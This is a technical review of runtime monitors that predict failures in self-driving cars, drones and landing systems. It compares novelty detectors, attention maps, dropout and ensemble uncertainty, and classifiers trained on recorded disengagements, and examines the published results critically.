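When the researchers added heavy fog to the images, the network's error rate rose to 29% and the monitor caught 96% of the errors. But the monitor rejected nearly every image, including correctly handled ones that made up 67% of the set. Dario and colleagues consider a high rejection rate acceptable for corrupted images because such images are rare in practice. That seems reasonable for heavy noise, where the network was wrong on 82% of images and the monitor rejected them all. It seems less reasonable for fog, which can last for a whole approach.

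The monitor also missed a dangerous change. Medium frosted-glass blur nearly doubled the network's error rate, to 39%, but the monitor rejected 19% of the images both with and without the blur. The blur evidently made the runway harder to locate without pushing the four measurements far outside their usual range. Dario and colleagues deliberately used a simple monitor to illustrate the principle. A better one might detect the blur, but it would still have the problem that most foggy images were harmless to this network.

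Other researchers have tried to compare the content of images instead of their surface. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a monitor that uses large, general-purpose vision models to turn each driving image into a list of features and estimates how common such features were in the training data. The monitor recognised unfamiliar inputs better than existing methods and also flagged inputs that were likely to cause errors in later processing. For aircraft landing, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a white-box check of whether the model's internal representation contains the features it needs for its prediction, and presents this check as a supplement to novelty detection.

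### Planned paths on real roads

Novelty scores did much worse in a test on road recordings. In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) studied VAD, a network that turns camera images into a planned path for the next three seconds. They counted a failure when the path was more than two metres from the human driver's on average, or when it led to a collision that the human driver avoided. VAD failed on 31% of 5,119 frames. Unlike SelfOracle's scores, theirs measured how rare the network's internal features were in the training data. The AUROC was 0.500 for features of the front-camera image and 0.526 for features of VAD's view from above, so the scores were hardly better than guessing.

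The same approach worked moderately well on LaneSegNet, a network that maps the surrounding lanes. Novelty scores predicted which frames would have lanes more than half a metre out of place on average, with an AUROC between 0.636 and 0.729. The results may differ from VAD's because an odd-looking image makes lanes hard to trace, whereas the look of a street gives little information about how fast a particular person chose to drive along it. Many of VAD's errors concerned speed or timing. After three seconds, 79% of its planned positions were more than a metre too far forward or back, but only 32% were more than a metre to one side.

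For the same reason, the VAD figures are weaker evidence about safety than they appear. VAD never controlled the car in these recordings, and a path two metres from the human driver's may be safe. The result does show that a novelty score can be useful for one part of a driving system and useless for another. Advani and colleagues predicted VAD's failures much better, with an AUROC of up to 0.900, using monitors trained on examples of failure.

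### Drones that hesitate

An autoencoder can also detect unusual behaviour instead of unusual images. MazraehKhatiri (2026), in *Simulation-Based Testing and Runtime Monitoring for Autonomous Robotic Systems*, built a monitor called Superialist for simulated drones that fly around obstacles. Its autoencoder receives five seconds of heading commands, which tell the drone which way to face. The drone has a single forward-facing camera and must turn to find a way through, so the commands swing back and forth when its software cannot settle on a path. The autoencoder learned from flight far from any obstacle, where the headings are steady, so it reconstructs the swings poorly.

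Three people examined plots of 731 flights, in two test sets, and judged whether each flight was erratic and whether it was unsafe, which usually meant passing within a metre of an obstacle. Superialist's precision for erratic flights was 90% on one set and 96% on the other, but for unsafe flights it was only 43% and 74%. Its first warning came on average 50 and 42 seconds before the drone was within a metre of an obstacle, much earlier than in the car experiments.

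Most of the lost precision comes from erratic flights that were safe. Only 50% of the erratic flights in the first set and 74% in the second were unsafe, so even a monitor that recognised erratic flights perfectly could not have had a higher precision than that. In the other erratic flights, the drone hesitated and then found a safe way through. In the two sets, 36% and 11% of the unsafe flights were not erratic, because the drone flew smoothly along a bad path. The link between erratic and unsafe flight may be even weaker than these figures suggest, since the same people judged both from the same plots.

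A monitor would raise fewer false alarms if its designers knew which kinds of novelty make a system drive worse. *Fail2Drive* (2026), a benchmark for simulated cars, can help identify them. It pairs each route containing something new, such as an unfamiliar object or unusual behaviour by other road users, with an ordinary route that has an equivalent traffic situation at the same place. If a car fails only on the altered route, the novelty is the likely cause. If it fails on both, the car has a fault in familiar conditions, which a novelty detector would probably miss.

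## Measuring the uncertainty of the network itself

SelfOracle scores only the camera image, so it gives a foggy road the same score whether the network steers well or badly in fog. A white-box monitor computes its score from the steering network. ThirdEye, a tool that PRECRIME helped to fund, identifies which pixels influence the steering angle. Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles measure how much the angle varies across different versions of the network.

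### Attention maps

Software can calculate how much a steering network's output would change if one pixel of the image became slightly brighter. If f is the network and x is the image, this is the derivative ∂f(x)/∂x. Calculating it for every pixel gives an attention map the same size as the image. On an ordinary road, the brightest parts of the map tend to follow the edges of the lane. *ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) shows a map from a few seconds before a car left the road, in which much of the brightness has moved to the background.

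A single map is unreliable because the derivative can differ sharply between two nearly identical images. A method called SmoothGrad makes several copies of the image, adds random noise to each, calculates a map for every copy and averages the maps. ThirdEye uses 20 copies. It then reduces the averaged map to one number, for which Stocco and colleagues tried three formulas:

- The average is the mean brightness of the map. Suppose 400 of a map's 10,000 pixels have a value of 0.8 and the rest are 0, which gives an average of 0.032. If the influence spreads thinly over 2,000 pixels with a value of 0.3, the average rises to 0.06.
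- The change over time subtracts the previous map from the current one and averages the differences. A map that keeps changing may mean that the network has no stable basis for its output.
- The reconstruction error comes from an autoencoder like SelfOracle's, but one that learned to rebuild attention maps instead of camera images.

The published formula for the change over time averages signed differences, so brightening in one place cancels dimming in another. If the code follows the formula exactly, a bright patch that jumped from the road to the sky would score zero.

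ThirdEye takes either the mean or the maximum score in each time window and raises an alarm when that value exceeds a threshold fitted to sunny driving. The maximum worked much better. In one drive, a car controlled by a deliberately faulty network missed a right-hand bend and went straight off the road. ThirdEye's score rose a few seconds beforehand. SelfOracle's score passed its threshold only once the car was off the road, because the images looked ordinary until then.

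### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout is a common training technique that switches off a random share of a network's units at each step, so that the network does not come to depend on a few of them. Developers normally turn dropout off after training, and the same image then always produces the same angle. In Monte Carlo dropout, they leave it on. The monitor runs each image through the network M times, with different units switched off each time, and calculates the variance of the resulting angles y₁ to y_M around their mean ȳ:

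variance = (1/M) × Σ (yₘ − ȳ)²

Gal and Ghahramani, who proposed the method in 2016, showed that the runs approximate samples from a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed set. The variance therefore estimates how much the answer depends on which plausible set of weights the network has. The same calculation works for a planned path. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026) applies it to predicted positions on a highway, with a separate mean and spread for each moment.

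The method needs only one trained network, but that network must contain dropout layers. Grewal and colleagues added a dropout layer between each pair of layers in the steering network DAVE-2 and retrained it. They tried dropout rates from 5% to 35%, because networks with rates above 40% could not complete a lap.

### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble consists of several networks with the same design and training data. Each starts from different random weights and usually processes the data in a different order, so each ends up with different final weights. Training pushes the networks towards the same answers on familiar images but not on unfamiliar ones, where their answers may differ.

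Here is an invented example with five networks and one gentle bend:

| Road | Five steering angles | Mean | Variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dry, in daylight | 1.9°, 2.0°, 2.0°, 2.0°, 2.1° | 2.0° | 0.004 |
| In heavy snow | −3°, 1°, 2°, 4°, 6° | 2.0° | 9.2 |

In snow, the angles differ from their mean by −5, −1, 0, 2 and 4 degrees. The squares add up to 46, and dividing by five gives a variance of 9.2. The mean is 2° in both rows, so a monitor that received only the combined output would not detect the difference.

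This spread estimates epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge that more or better training data can reduce. Adding snowy drives to the training set should bring the five angles closer together. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the situation, and more data of the same kind does not remove it. If half of all drivers turn left at a fork and half turn right, another thousand recordings will not make it possible to predict which way the next driver will turn.

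An ensemble can estimate both kinds if each network outputs a variance σ² as well as a mean μ. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review of such methods, gives the usual split:

total variance = average of the σ² values + variance of the μ values

The first term is the aleatoric part and the second is the epistemic part. A network that outputs only a steering angle has no σ², so an ensemble of such networks measures only the second term. This can be dangerous at the fork. Such networks are usually trained to minimise squared error, and the angle with the smallest squared error there is the average of left and right. All five networks may then output nearly the same angle, which steers the car straight at the divider.

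### The comparison on 265 failures

Grewal and colleagues compared the two uncertainty methods with SelfOracle and ThirdEye on recorded drives from the Udacity simulator. The drives contained 265 failures from three sources:

- Extreme weather combined rain, snow, fog or darkness with large changes in the light.
- Moderate weather had rain, snow or fog at ten intensities, without the changes in light.
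- Deliberately faulty networks drove in sunshine. DeepCrime, the PRECRIME tool that plants faults, had given them defects such as wrongly labelled training data.

For each failure, the researchers checked whether the predictor raised an alarm in a window one, two or three seconds beforehand. They ranked the predictors by the F3 score, which combines precision P and recall R but gives recall more weight:

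F3 = 10PR / (9P + R)

In terms of counts, F3 equals 10TP / (10TP + 9FN + FP), where TP is the number of correct alarms, FN the number of missed failures and FP the number of false alarms. A missed failure therefore counts as much as nine false alarms. The invented predictor from the first section, with 40 correct alarms, 10 missed failures and 95 false alarms, has an F3 of 400 / (400 + 90 + 95) = 0.68, although its precision is only 30%. Its F1 score, the more common measure, which weights precision and recall equally, would be 0.43. A predictor with a high F3 can thus still raise many false alarms.

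The table gives averages over the three sources of failure, with F3 on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Predictor | Precision | Recall | F3 | F3 at 1 s | F3 at 2 s | F3 at 3 s | Time per image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ensemble of 50 | 96% | 94% | 94 | 100 | 99 | 84 | 17.7 ms |
| Ensemble of 10 | 79% | 96% | 92 | 96 | 94 | 85 | under 5 ms |
| Ensemble of 5 | 78% | 94% | 90 | 96 | 93 | 80 | 2.5 ms |
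| Monte Carlo dropout, 32 runs | 37% | 92% | 76 | 81 | 79 | 69 | 13.6 ms |
| SelfOracle | 60% | 79% | 75 | 89 | 75 | 61 | 12.8 ms |
| ThirdEye | 24% | 88% | 66 | 69 | 66 | 62 | far slower |

Ensembles did best overall. An ensemble of five scored almost as high on F3 as one of fifty, but it raised about seven times as many false alarms per correct alarm. Monte Carlo dropout did not improve with more runs. Its F3 was 76 with 32 runs, 73 with 64 and 74 with 128.

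SelfOracle's results depended heavily on the cause of the failure. In extreme weather its F3 was 92, above the small ensembles' 87 and behind only the ensemble of 50, which scored 100. On the faulty networks, which drove in familiar sunshine, its F3 fell to 57, while the ensembles scored 93 to 95.

The ensembles scored lower when predicting failures three seconds ahead, mostly because of moderate weather. In moderate weather, the ensemble of 50 caught every failure one or two seconds ahead but only 70% of them three seconds ahead. In extreme weather, it caught every failure at every lead time. The drop matters because Grewal and colleagues, citing earlier work, treat three seconds as enough time to avoid a failure at the simulated car's constant 30 miles per hour. The car covers about 40 metres in that time.

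A camera that takes 20 frames a second leaves 50 milliseconds to process each one, so even the ensemble of 50 was fast enough on the researchers' desktop processor. ThirdEye took about 105 times as long as an ensemble because it has to calculate new maps for every image. But the ensemble was made of copies of DAVE-2, which take up only 4.7 MB each, and modern driving systems are far larger. *ELLIPSE* (2026) calls the delay from repeated passes through a network prohibitive for robots that act in real time, and instead proposes a network that outputs its prediction and its uncertainty in one pass.

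### Why ThirdEye's results fell

*ThirdEye*'s abstract reports that the tool predicted 98% of failures, which is its recall. Its precision was only 44% in the 2022 experiments and 24% in the later comparison. The table compares the same version of ThirdEye, which uses the change over time and the maximum in each window.

| | *ThirdEye* (2022) | Grewal and colleagues (2024) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failures | 349 | 265 |
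| Detection window | Fixed at 15 frames | Follows each recording's frame rate |
| Target false alarm rate in sunshine | 5% | 5% |
| Recall | 99% | 88% |
| Precision | 44% | 24% |
| F3 | 85 | 66 |

The results did get worse, and the windows are a likely reason. Different computers recorded the drives at different frame rates, so 15 frames did not always cover the same length of time. At 30 frames a second, for example, they would cover only half a second. Grewal and colleagues recalculated the windows from the actual frame rates and say this changed the results for both older tools.

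ThirdEye's threshold affects its ranking but does not explain the drop, because both studies used the same one. In the later comparison, each method used the threshold that gave it the best F3. These thresholds allowed a false alarm rate in sunshine of 5% for ThirdEye, 1% for SelfOracle and Monte Carlo dropout, and 0.1% for the ensembles. Part of ThirdEye's low precision therefore comes from choosing thresholds to maximise F3.

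ThirdEye's original lead over SelfOracle was probably also smaller than it appeared. Stocco and colleagues reported an average F3 of 57 for SelfOracle, partly because of a score of 33 in extreme weather. But they also reported a precision of 23% and a recall of 87% in those conditions, which give an F3 of about 68. If the 33 is an error, SelfOracle's average also rises to about 68, still well below ThirdEye's 85.

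### How fair the comparison was

Grewal and colleagues had to retrain DAVE-2 for both uncertainty methods, because dropout needs extra layers and an ensemble needs extra networks. They used the original trained networks for SelfOracle and ThirdEye, so some of the difference in results may come from the networks rather than the scoring methods.

All the drives were existing recordings, so the new networks scored images from a car that another network had steered. This matters most for the drives steered by faulty networks. The researchers kept only new networks that could drive several laps in sunshine without failing, so the ensembles that scored these drives appear to have consisted of healthy networks. Their disagreement would then reflect the car's unusual position on the road rather than the faulty network's uncertainty. Developers could still use such a monitor, but if they had fifty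 healthy networks, it would make more sense to let one of them steer.

The ensembles' high precision is also hard to interpret. Grewal and colleagues write that they counted false alarms on sunny drives, but also that they measured precision in anomalous conditions. If they counted false alarms only on sunny drives, a monitor that sounded continuously through a snowstorm could still have a precision of 100%. The original SelfOracle experiments counted false alarms in darkness and bad weather. SelfOracle's precision was 28% in those experiments, which used a looser threshold, and 60% in the comparison by Grewal and colleagues.

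Finally, the researchers chose the best ensemble sizes, dropout rates and thresholds using the same failures they reported results on. This tends to make results look better than they would be on new drives. It probably does not explain the whole gap between the ensembles and the other methods, since the ensembles did well at every threshold. The evidence that ensembles beat the other three methods in this simulator is fairly strong, but the 96% precision should not be assumed to hold on a real road.

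### When the networks agree and are wrong

If cones close the lane on the gentle bend from the earlier example, the correct angle changes from 2° to 8°. If no training drive included cones, all five networks may have learned to follow the painted lines, and they might output 1.9°, 2.0°, 2.0°, 2.0° and 2.1°. The variance would be 0.004, the same as on the open road, although every network would be wrong by about 6°.

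Statisticians split the expected squared error of a prediction into three parts:

expected squared error = noise + bias² + variance

Bias is the error that remains after averaging over many trained networks. In the example, it is 6° and its square is 36. Disagreement between networks can reveal only variance, so Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, argue that methods of this kind are incomplete. They trained ensembles on artificial data with known correct answers. In one region, all the networks failed to learn the true curve but disagreed little. Their noise estimates there were too high because they attributed the error to randomness in the data.

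An ensemble also misses part of the variance, because its members share one training set. To measure this part, Jiménez and colleagues drew 20 new datasets from the same source and trained 10 networks on each. Predictions varied more across these 200 networks than within an ordinary ensemble of 10. They recommend treating an ensemble's estimate as a lower bound on the reducible uncertainty. Strong disagreement among the networks in a failure predictor is therefore a reason for concern, but agreement is only weak evidence that the system is safe.

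Training networks from different starting weights does not guarantee different predictions either. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found that, in networks that process linked data points, the members of each ensemble converged to very similar predictions and kept agreeing when the data changed and their errors grew. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) concludes that developers of networks that stand in for engineering simulations have to check by experiment whether ensemble members respond differently to unfamiliar inputs.

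The problem may grow with the size of the networks. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) shows that the averaged predictions of separate ensembles differ less as the ensembles grow. If a large network behaves internally like an average of many smaller ones, several such networks would also tend to agree, even when they were wrong. DAVE-2 is very small by current standards, so Grewal and colleagues' results cannot show whether this happens in a modern driving system.

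### Newer driving systems and drones

Many recent driving systems plan a path several seconds long instead of a single steering angle. Hydra-MDP, for example, gives a score to each of 8,192 possible paths and chooses the highest. Sima, Chitta and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur*, measured this planner's uncertainty without training a second network. They took 100 candidate paths, sorted them into five directions from sharp left to sharp right, and added up the scores in each direction. After converting the totals into shares p₁ to p₅, they calculated the entropy:

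H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

H is 0 if one direction has the whole score and ln 5, or about 1.61, if all five have equal shares. An alarm sounded when H exceeded 0.8, about half of the maximum. Grouping the paths matters because many of the 8,192 are nearly identical, and a planner that divides its score among twenty ways of going straight is not really uncertain about direction.

On recordings of real driving, this measure caught 62.8% of the frames in which the plan failed. A plan failed if its overall score was zero, which can happen when it would cause a collision or leave the drivable area. The alarm was correct on 73.6% of all frames, whereas a monitor that never raised an alarm would have been correct on 84.4%, because most plans succeeded. These figures imply a false alarm rate of about 24% and a precision of about 32%, both much worse than for ensembles in the Udacity simulator.

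If 15.6% of the frames scored zero, the planner's average score could be at most 84.4 out of 100, but Sima and colleagues report an average of 90.3 on the same test set. The precision is therefore only a rough estimate. The recall is unaffected, but more than a third of the failures still go undetected.

*Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Wintel, Høeg and colleagues, 2025) describes EnDfuser, a driving system that uses its own uncertainty to decide when to brake. EnDfuser plans with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a path step by step. Starting from 128 different samples of noise gives 128 possible paths for the next two seconds, and the car brakes if the speeds along them vary too much. Sampling the paths together made EnDfuser only slightly slower than the system it builds on, at 29 frames a second compared with 33.

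The benefit was small. On a dense-traffic benchmark in the CARLA simulator, the rule reduced collisions with other vehicles from 1.1 to 1.02 per kilometre. The car also ran out of time more often, so its overall driving score did not improve. On an easier benchmark, the score rose by 1.7%.

All 128 paths came from one network, so their spread mostly reflects the range of plausible driving that the network learned. This is closer to aleatoric uncertainty than to disagreement between the networks in an ensemble. At a junction where a driver could reasonably wait or go, the speeds may vary widely even though both choices are safe. This may be one reason why a rule that simply brakes gained so little.

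For aircraft, *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) uses uncertainty estimates to decide during operation whether a camera-based landing aid is available. It checks the estimated position with an adaptation of RAIM, a method that satellite navigation receivers use to monitor their own reliability. Researchers have begun to test the same tools in surgical robotics. *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compares ensembles with Monte Carlo dropout on robots that handle soft tissue.

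Research on drones uses "uncertainty" in a different sense. Khatiri, Mohammadi Amin and colleagues (2025), in *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety*, simulated more than 5,000 flights. They inferred "decision uncertainty" from erratic control signals, the evidence that Superialist uses, rather than from variance inside a network.

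## Predictors trained on recorded failures

A supervised predictor learns from recordings to distinguish harmless oddities from those that usually precede an accident. Novelty and uncertainty scores cannot make this distinction because they are computed without examples of failure. To build the predictor, engineers run the system until it has failed many times, label the seconds before each failure as dangerous and stretches of uneventful operation as safe, and train a classifier to tell them apart. During use, the classifier takes the latest few seconds of data and outputs a failure probability.

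This method trains a predictor directly on failures, the events it should predict. But it needs many recorded failures, preferably from the same system, and it may miss kinds of failure that are absent from the recordings.

### The BMW test drives

Christopher Kuhn and Eckehard Steinbach of the Technical University of Munich tried the method on public roads with the BMW Group. For *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems* (2022), Kuhn used six months of recordings from BMW's prototype self-driving cars on city streets and highways near Munich. A safety driver sat at the wheel throughout. Kuhn counted every disengagement of the automated mode as a failure, whether the car handed back control or the safety driver took over.

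Kuhn extracted the ten seconds before each of the 2,549 disengagements and added 2,549 ten-second clips chosen at random from drives without a disengagement. The clips total about 14 hours, the figure the published work gives for the dataset, but the drives they came from were much longer. Kuhn then divided the clips into overlapping three-second samples and gave each sample its clip's label. A sample that ended seven seconds before a takeover therefore counts as a failure, even if nothing had visibly gone wrong by then.

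Kuhn trained a separate classifier on each of three kinds of data:

- The vehicle state consists of the speed, the steering angle, the forward and sideways acceleration, and the rate of turning.
- The camera classifier uses four greyscale frames taken one second apart. Subtracting each frame from the next removes most of what stays still and leaves moving objects, such as a car cutting in.
- The planned path consists of 30 points that the car intends to reach over the next three seconds. A car that keeps revising its plan may be in difficulty before its actual movement changes.

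In late fusion, each classifier makes its own prediction and the system combines only the results. Kuhn averaged them. If the three failure probabilities are 0.35, 0.60 and 0.85, the fused probability is 0.60. The alternative, early fusion, feeds all the data into one network, which may learn to rely on the images and ignore the rest. With late fusion, engineers can also see which classifier caused an alarm and add a new one without retraining the others.

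The system makes ten predictions a second and averages the fused probability over the last three seconds to suppress brief spikes. This delays some warnings. If the probability jumps from 0.2 to 0.9, the average takes 1.3 seconds to pass 0.5.

| Data | Accuracy | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vehicle state | 78.8% | 0.852 |
| Planned path | 79.6% | 0.872 |
| Camera | 85.1% | 0.915 |
| Vehicle state and camera | 88.2% | 0.953 |
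| Planned path and camera | 88.8% | 0.956 |
| All three | 89.1% | 0.956 |

Combining all three caught over 86% of failures seven seconds before a disengagement, with a false alarm rate below 15%. *Introspective Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving Using Late Fusion*, a 2022 journal article by Kuhn, Steinbach and colleagues, covers only the vehicle state and the camera, and reports an accuracy of more than 85% seven seconds ahead with a false alarm rate of 20%.

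The supervised classifiers did far better than an uncertainty score. Kuhn also trained an ensemble of five steering networks and used their disagreement as a failure score. This score reached an AUROC of only 0.635, compared with 0.917 for the camera classifier on the same data. However, the five networks were not part of BMW's software, so their disagreement indicated how hard the road was for them, and a BMW prototype may hand back control for many reasons other than steering. The comparison shows the value of failure data from the system itself, but it does not fairly test an ensemble built from that system.

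### Slow streets and false alarms

Part of the accuracy probably comes from recognising places where takeovers are common. The cars drove more slowly before disengagements than in the random clips, and the vehicle-state classifier relied on this. Among the uneventful clips, the cars' average speed was almost twice as high in those it classified correctly as in those it mistook for failures. The cars were more than 50% faster before the failures it missed than before the ones it caught.

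Low speed is a legitimate clue because busy junctions are harder to drive through than open roads, but a driver learns little from an alarm that sounds at every busy junction. A stricter test would compare each disengagement with uneventful passes through the same junction. The training and test clips also came from the same set of drives, so some junctions may appear in both.

Because Kuhn chose the uneventful clips at random, the false alarm rate on them should be about the same in ordinary driving on those roads. At 15%, the alarm would be on for about nine minutes in every hour. If the car disengaged once an hour and the alarm was on for 86% of the seven seconds before each disengagement, those seconds would account for only about 1% of the alarm time.

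### What an intervention says about danger

Kuhn's practical reason for using disengagements is that crashes of supervised test cars are very rare, whereas a safety driver who takes over labels the scene as a failure without extra work. These labels are imperfect. *Impact of Level 2/3 Automated Driving Technology on Road Work Zone Safety* (2025) cites research that found one accident for every 178 disengagements, but nobody can tell how many more disengagements would have led to a crash if the driver had not acted.

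*InterScenes* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses recordings from Shanghai to compare takeovers with ordinary encounters in traffic, and shows how much interventions vary. Time to collision is how long two road users would take to collide if they kept moving as they were. The shortest time to collision had a median of 0.97 seconds in takeovers and 2.99 seconds in ordinary encounters, so takeovers were more dangerous on the whole. But in one case the driver took over while there was still plenty of room, and later explained that they had acted on how the situation was likely to develop.

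A clip can also be wrongly labelled a success if the safety driver does not notice the car's mistake or other road users correct it. Automatic disengagements follow rules in the car's safety system, such as a minimum distance to other vehicles, so the classifier may partly learn to predict when those rules will apply. Predicting manual takeovers is more valuable because the car would otherwise have kept driving itself. Kuhn suggests separating the two kinds of disengagement in future work.

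The driver's own movements can also make prediction look easier than it is. A driver who is about to take over may already be pressing the brake, and a classifier that uses this signal has detected the takeover rather than predicted it. In *BATON*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested detection and prediction separately on 1,793 takeovers in ordinary cars with driver assistance. When they withheld every signal of a driver override and ended each recording before the override began, all their models scored close to the base rate, hardly better than guessing.

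This result is hard to reconcile with the BMW figures. Early braking by the safety driver may have helped Kuhn's classifiers in the final second or two, but it can hardly explain their accuracy seven seconds ahead. The difference more likely comes from the data. Kuhn studied one company's prototypes in one region, while Wang and colleagues used 99 car models and tested on drivers and vehicles that were not in the training data. Owners of these cars probably also take over for many routine reasons, such as turning into their own street. The BMW result may therefore depend on using a single fleet whose takeovers have similar causes.

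### Failures of a new kind

A classifier trained on past failures has no direct evidence about failures that have never happened. According to the Technical University of Munich's *New early warning system for self-driving cars* (2021), the BMW system can recognise only situations of a kind it has seen before. If engineers change the software to fix the faults behind the recorded disengagements, part of the training data will also describe failures that no longer occur.

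Kuhn found some evidence of this weakness in a different task, predicting which pixels of a street scene a network would assign to the wrong category. A predictor trained on recorded errors did better than uncertainty scores on average but worse on rare categories. Combining the approaches improved the overall result, which suggests that they catch partly different errors.

Another option is to describe failures in words. In *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025), researchers gave a list of failure types found in earlier recordings to a model that processes images and text, and asked it to look for possible safety violations. This monitor generalised better to unfamiliar data than classifiers trained on specific sets of failures. A description such as "misjudges a vehicle that is cutting in" may cover scenes that look quite different from the recorded ones.

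### Learning from very rare failures

The better a system works, the fewer failures there are to learn from. Suppose a dataset contains 12,600 safe moments for each dangerous one. A classifier that labels every moment safe would be right 99.99% of the time. Training usually processes examples in small batches. With 256 examples per batch, only about one batch in 49 would contain a dangerous moment, so nearly all the adjustments to the network would come from safe moments.

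Engineers can balance the data by repeating failures or discarding safe examples. Repetition encourages the network to memorise the few failures it has, and discarding examples loses information about normal operation. Kuhn's equal numbers of clips are a balance of the second kind. Balancing also inflates the predicted probabilities, but there is a correction for this:

real odds = odds on balanced data × (number of failures / number of safe examples)

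If the classifier outputs 0.9 on balanced data, the odds of failure are 9 to 1. If only one real window in about 500 precedes a failure, the real odds are about 9 to 500, and the probability is about 1.8%. This correction assumes that the classifier's probabilities were accurate on the balanced data.

Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems*, reduced the imbalance in stages. They tested their method on two standard simulations, a lunar lander that may crash and a two-legged walker that may fall. For the lander, the original imbalance was 12,600 to 1.

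A simple scoring model first trained on pairs of examples to give the dangerous one a higher score. Discarding everything with a low score removed 95% of the safe moments and kept 99% of the dangerous ones, which reduced the ratio of safe to dangerous moments to about 630 to 1. A more complex classifier then learned to separate the remaining examples. One half of it trained on equal numbers of safe and dangerous moments, and the other half on the natural mixture.

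Finally, Bai and colleagues adjusted the last layers using only runs that had ended in a failure. They trained the predicted probability at each step to match the prediction one step later, so information about the crash spread backwards to the moments before it.

The final lander model recognised 99.18% of dangerous moments and 99.06% of safe ones. With 12,600 safe moments for each dangerous one, an error rate of 0.94% on safe moments produces about 118 false alarms for each dangerous moment, so fewer than 1% of alarms would be correct. Bai and colleagues describe the method as having high precision and recall, but these recognition rates do not imply high precision. The walker model recognised 93.09% of dangerous moments and 91.66% of safe ones at a ratio of 15,600 to 1, which gives about 1,400 false alarms for each correct one. Consecutive false alarms may belong to a single event, and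 a stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more failures. Even so, a predictor needs a very low error rate on safe moments when failures are this rare.

An older method is to train the predictor on failures of weaker versions of the same system. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated humanoid to stand without falling. After 300,000 training attempts, one finished version fell once in about 110,000 attempts. Collecting enough of its falls to train a classifier would have taken longer than training the humanoid, so the researchers used falls from earlier versions and included the training stage as an input to the classifier.

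The classifier predicted how likely a fall was from each starting position. Uesato and colleagues tested the positions with the highest predicted likelihood and found a fall in a median of 33 attempts, compared with 110,000 for random testing. In a driving simulator, the median was 5 attempts instead of 1,000.

Testing mostly difficult positions exaggerates the failure rate, so each result needs a weight. If p(x) is how often a starting position x occurs normally and q(x) is how often the tester chooses it, the estimated failure rate over n tests is

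(1/n) × Σ cᵢ p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

where cᵢ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. For example, suppose difficult positions make up 1% of normal use but half of 1,000 tests. Each failure there counts as 0.01/0.5, or 1/50. If the tests produce 20 such failures and no others, the estimated failure rate is 20/50/1,000, or 0.04%. A poor classifier makes this method slower but does not bias the estimate, provided every position that can lead to a failure has some chance of selection.

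Uesato and colleagues used their classifier for tests before release, and it predicted failures only from the starting position. Failures recorded from earlier versions could also help train a runtime monitor, since developers of driverless cars have recordings from many such versions. This approach depends on the old and new versions failing in related ways, and Uesato and colleagues note that their method is not enough if the final system fails quite differently.

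### Whether a monitor needs the network's internals

Researchers often train classifiers called probes to predict failures from a network's internal values, hoping that these contain signs of trouble that the output does not. A probe leaves the network unchanged. Advani and colleagues, whose audit found novelty scores almost useless for the path planner VAD, also trained probes and compared them with classifiers that had no access to the internal values.

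A signal has marginal value if it predicts failures by itself, and incremental value if it improves a predictor that already uses the other available information. In Kuhn's results, the vehicle state alone gave an AUROC of 0.852, but adding it to the camera and the planned path left the AUROC at 0.956. The vehicle state therefore had high marginal value but almost no incremental value with this combination.

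The table shows the AUROC for several kinds of error. For LaneSegNet, which maps the surrounding lanes, the classifier without internals used only the predicted lanes. For VAD, it used the planned path, the vehicle state and the driving command, such as "turn left".

| Error to predict | Internals only | Without internals | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LaneSegNet: lanes over 0.5 m out of place on average | 0.780 | 0.825 | 0.811 |
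| VAD: path over 2 m from the human driver's on average | 0.868 | 0.924 | 0.917 |
| VAD: path over 1 m to one side after three seconds | 0.875 | 0.909 | 0.903 |
| VAD: path touches the road boundary where the human driver's did not | 0.780 | 0.818 | 0.802 |
| VAD: path within 1 m of another road user | 0.705 | 0.703 | – |

Adding the internals gave no statistically clear improvement in any of these tests. For LaneSegNet, the AUROC changed by −0.014 (95% confidence interval −0.035 to 0.008). VAD's internals would have seemed necessary if compared only with a weaker classifier. They gave an AUROC of 0.844 for predicting either a path error of over 2 m or a collision, which was higher than the planned path with the command (0.815) or the vehicle state with the command (0.753), but lower than all three together (0.900).

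The path results may be circular. The error is the distance between VAD's path and the human driver's, and the classifier without internals receives VAD's path as an input. If that path covers 60 metres in three seconds on a street where people usually cover 30, the classifier can predict a large error from the unusual distance alone, without detecting any danger.

Advani and colleagues therefore added the last two errors in the table, which depend on the position of the road boundary or of other road users. The classifier without internals receives neither position, yet it predicted contact with the boundary better than the classifier given only the internals, and adding the internals to its inputs did not help. The two classifiers were about equally good at predicting distance to other road users, but neither did very well. Circularity is therefore unlikely to explain the overall finding,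 although it may partly explain the high scores for path errors.

Some of the high scores also come from recognising turns, much as Kuhn's classifier recognised slow driving. Most cases where VAD's final direction differed from the human driver's by more than 10 degrees were on bends, so the driving command alone predicted this error with an AUROC of 0.795. On sharply curved paths, where the error was most common, every classifier performed close to chance.

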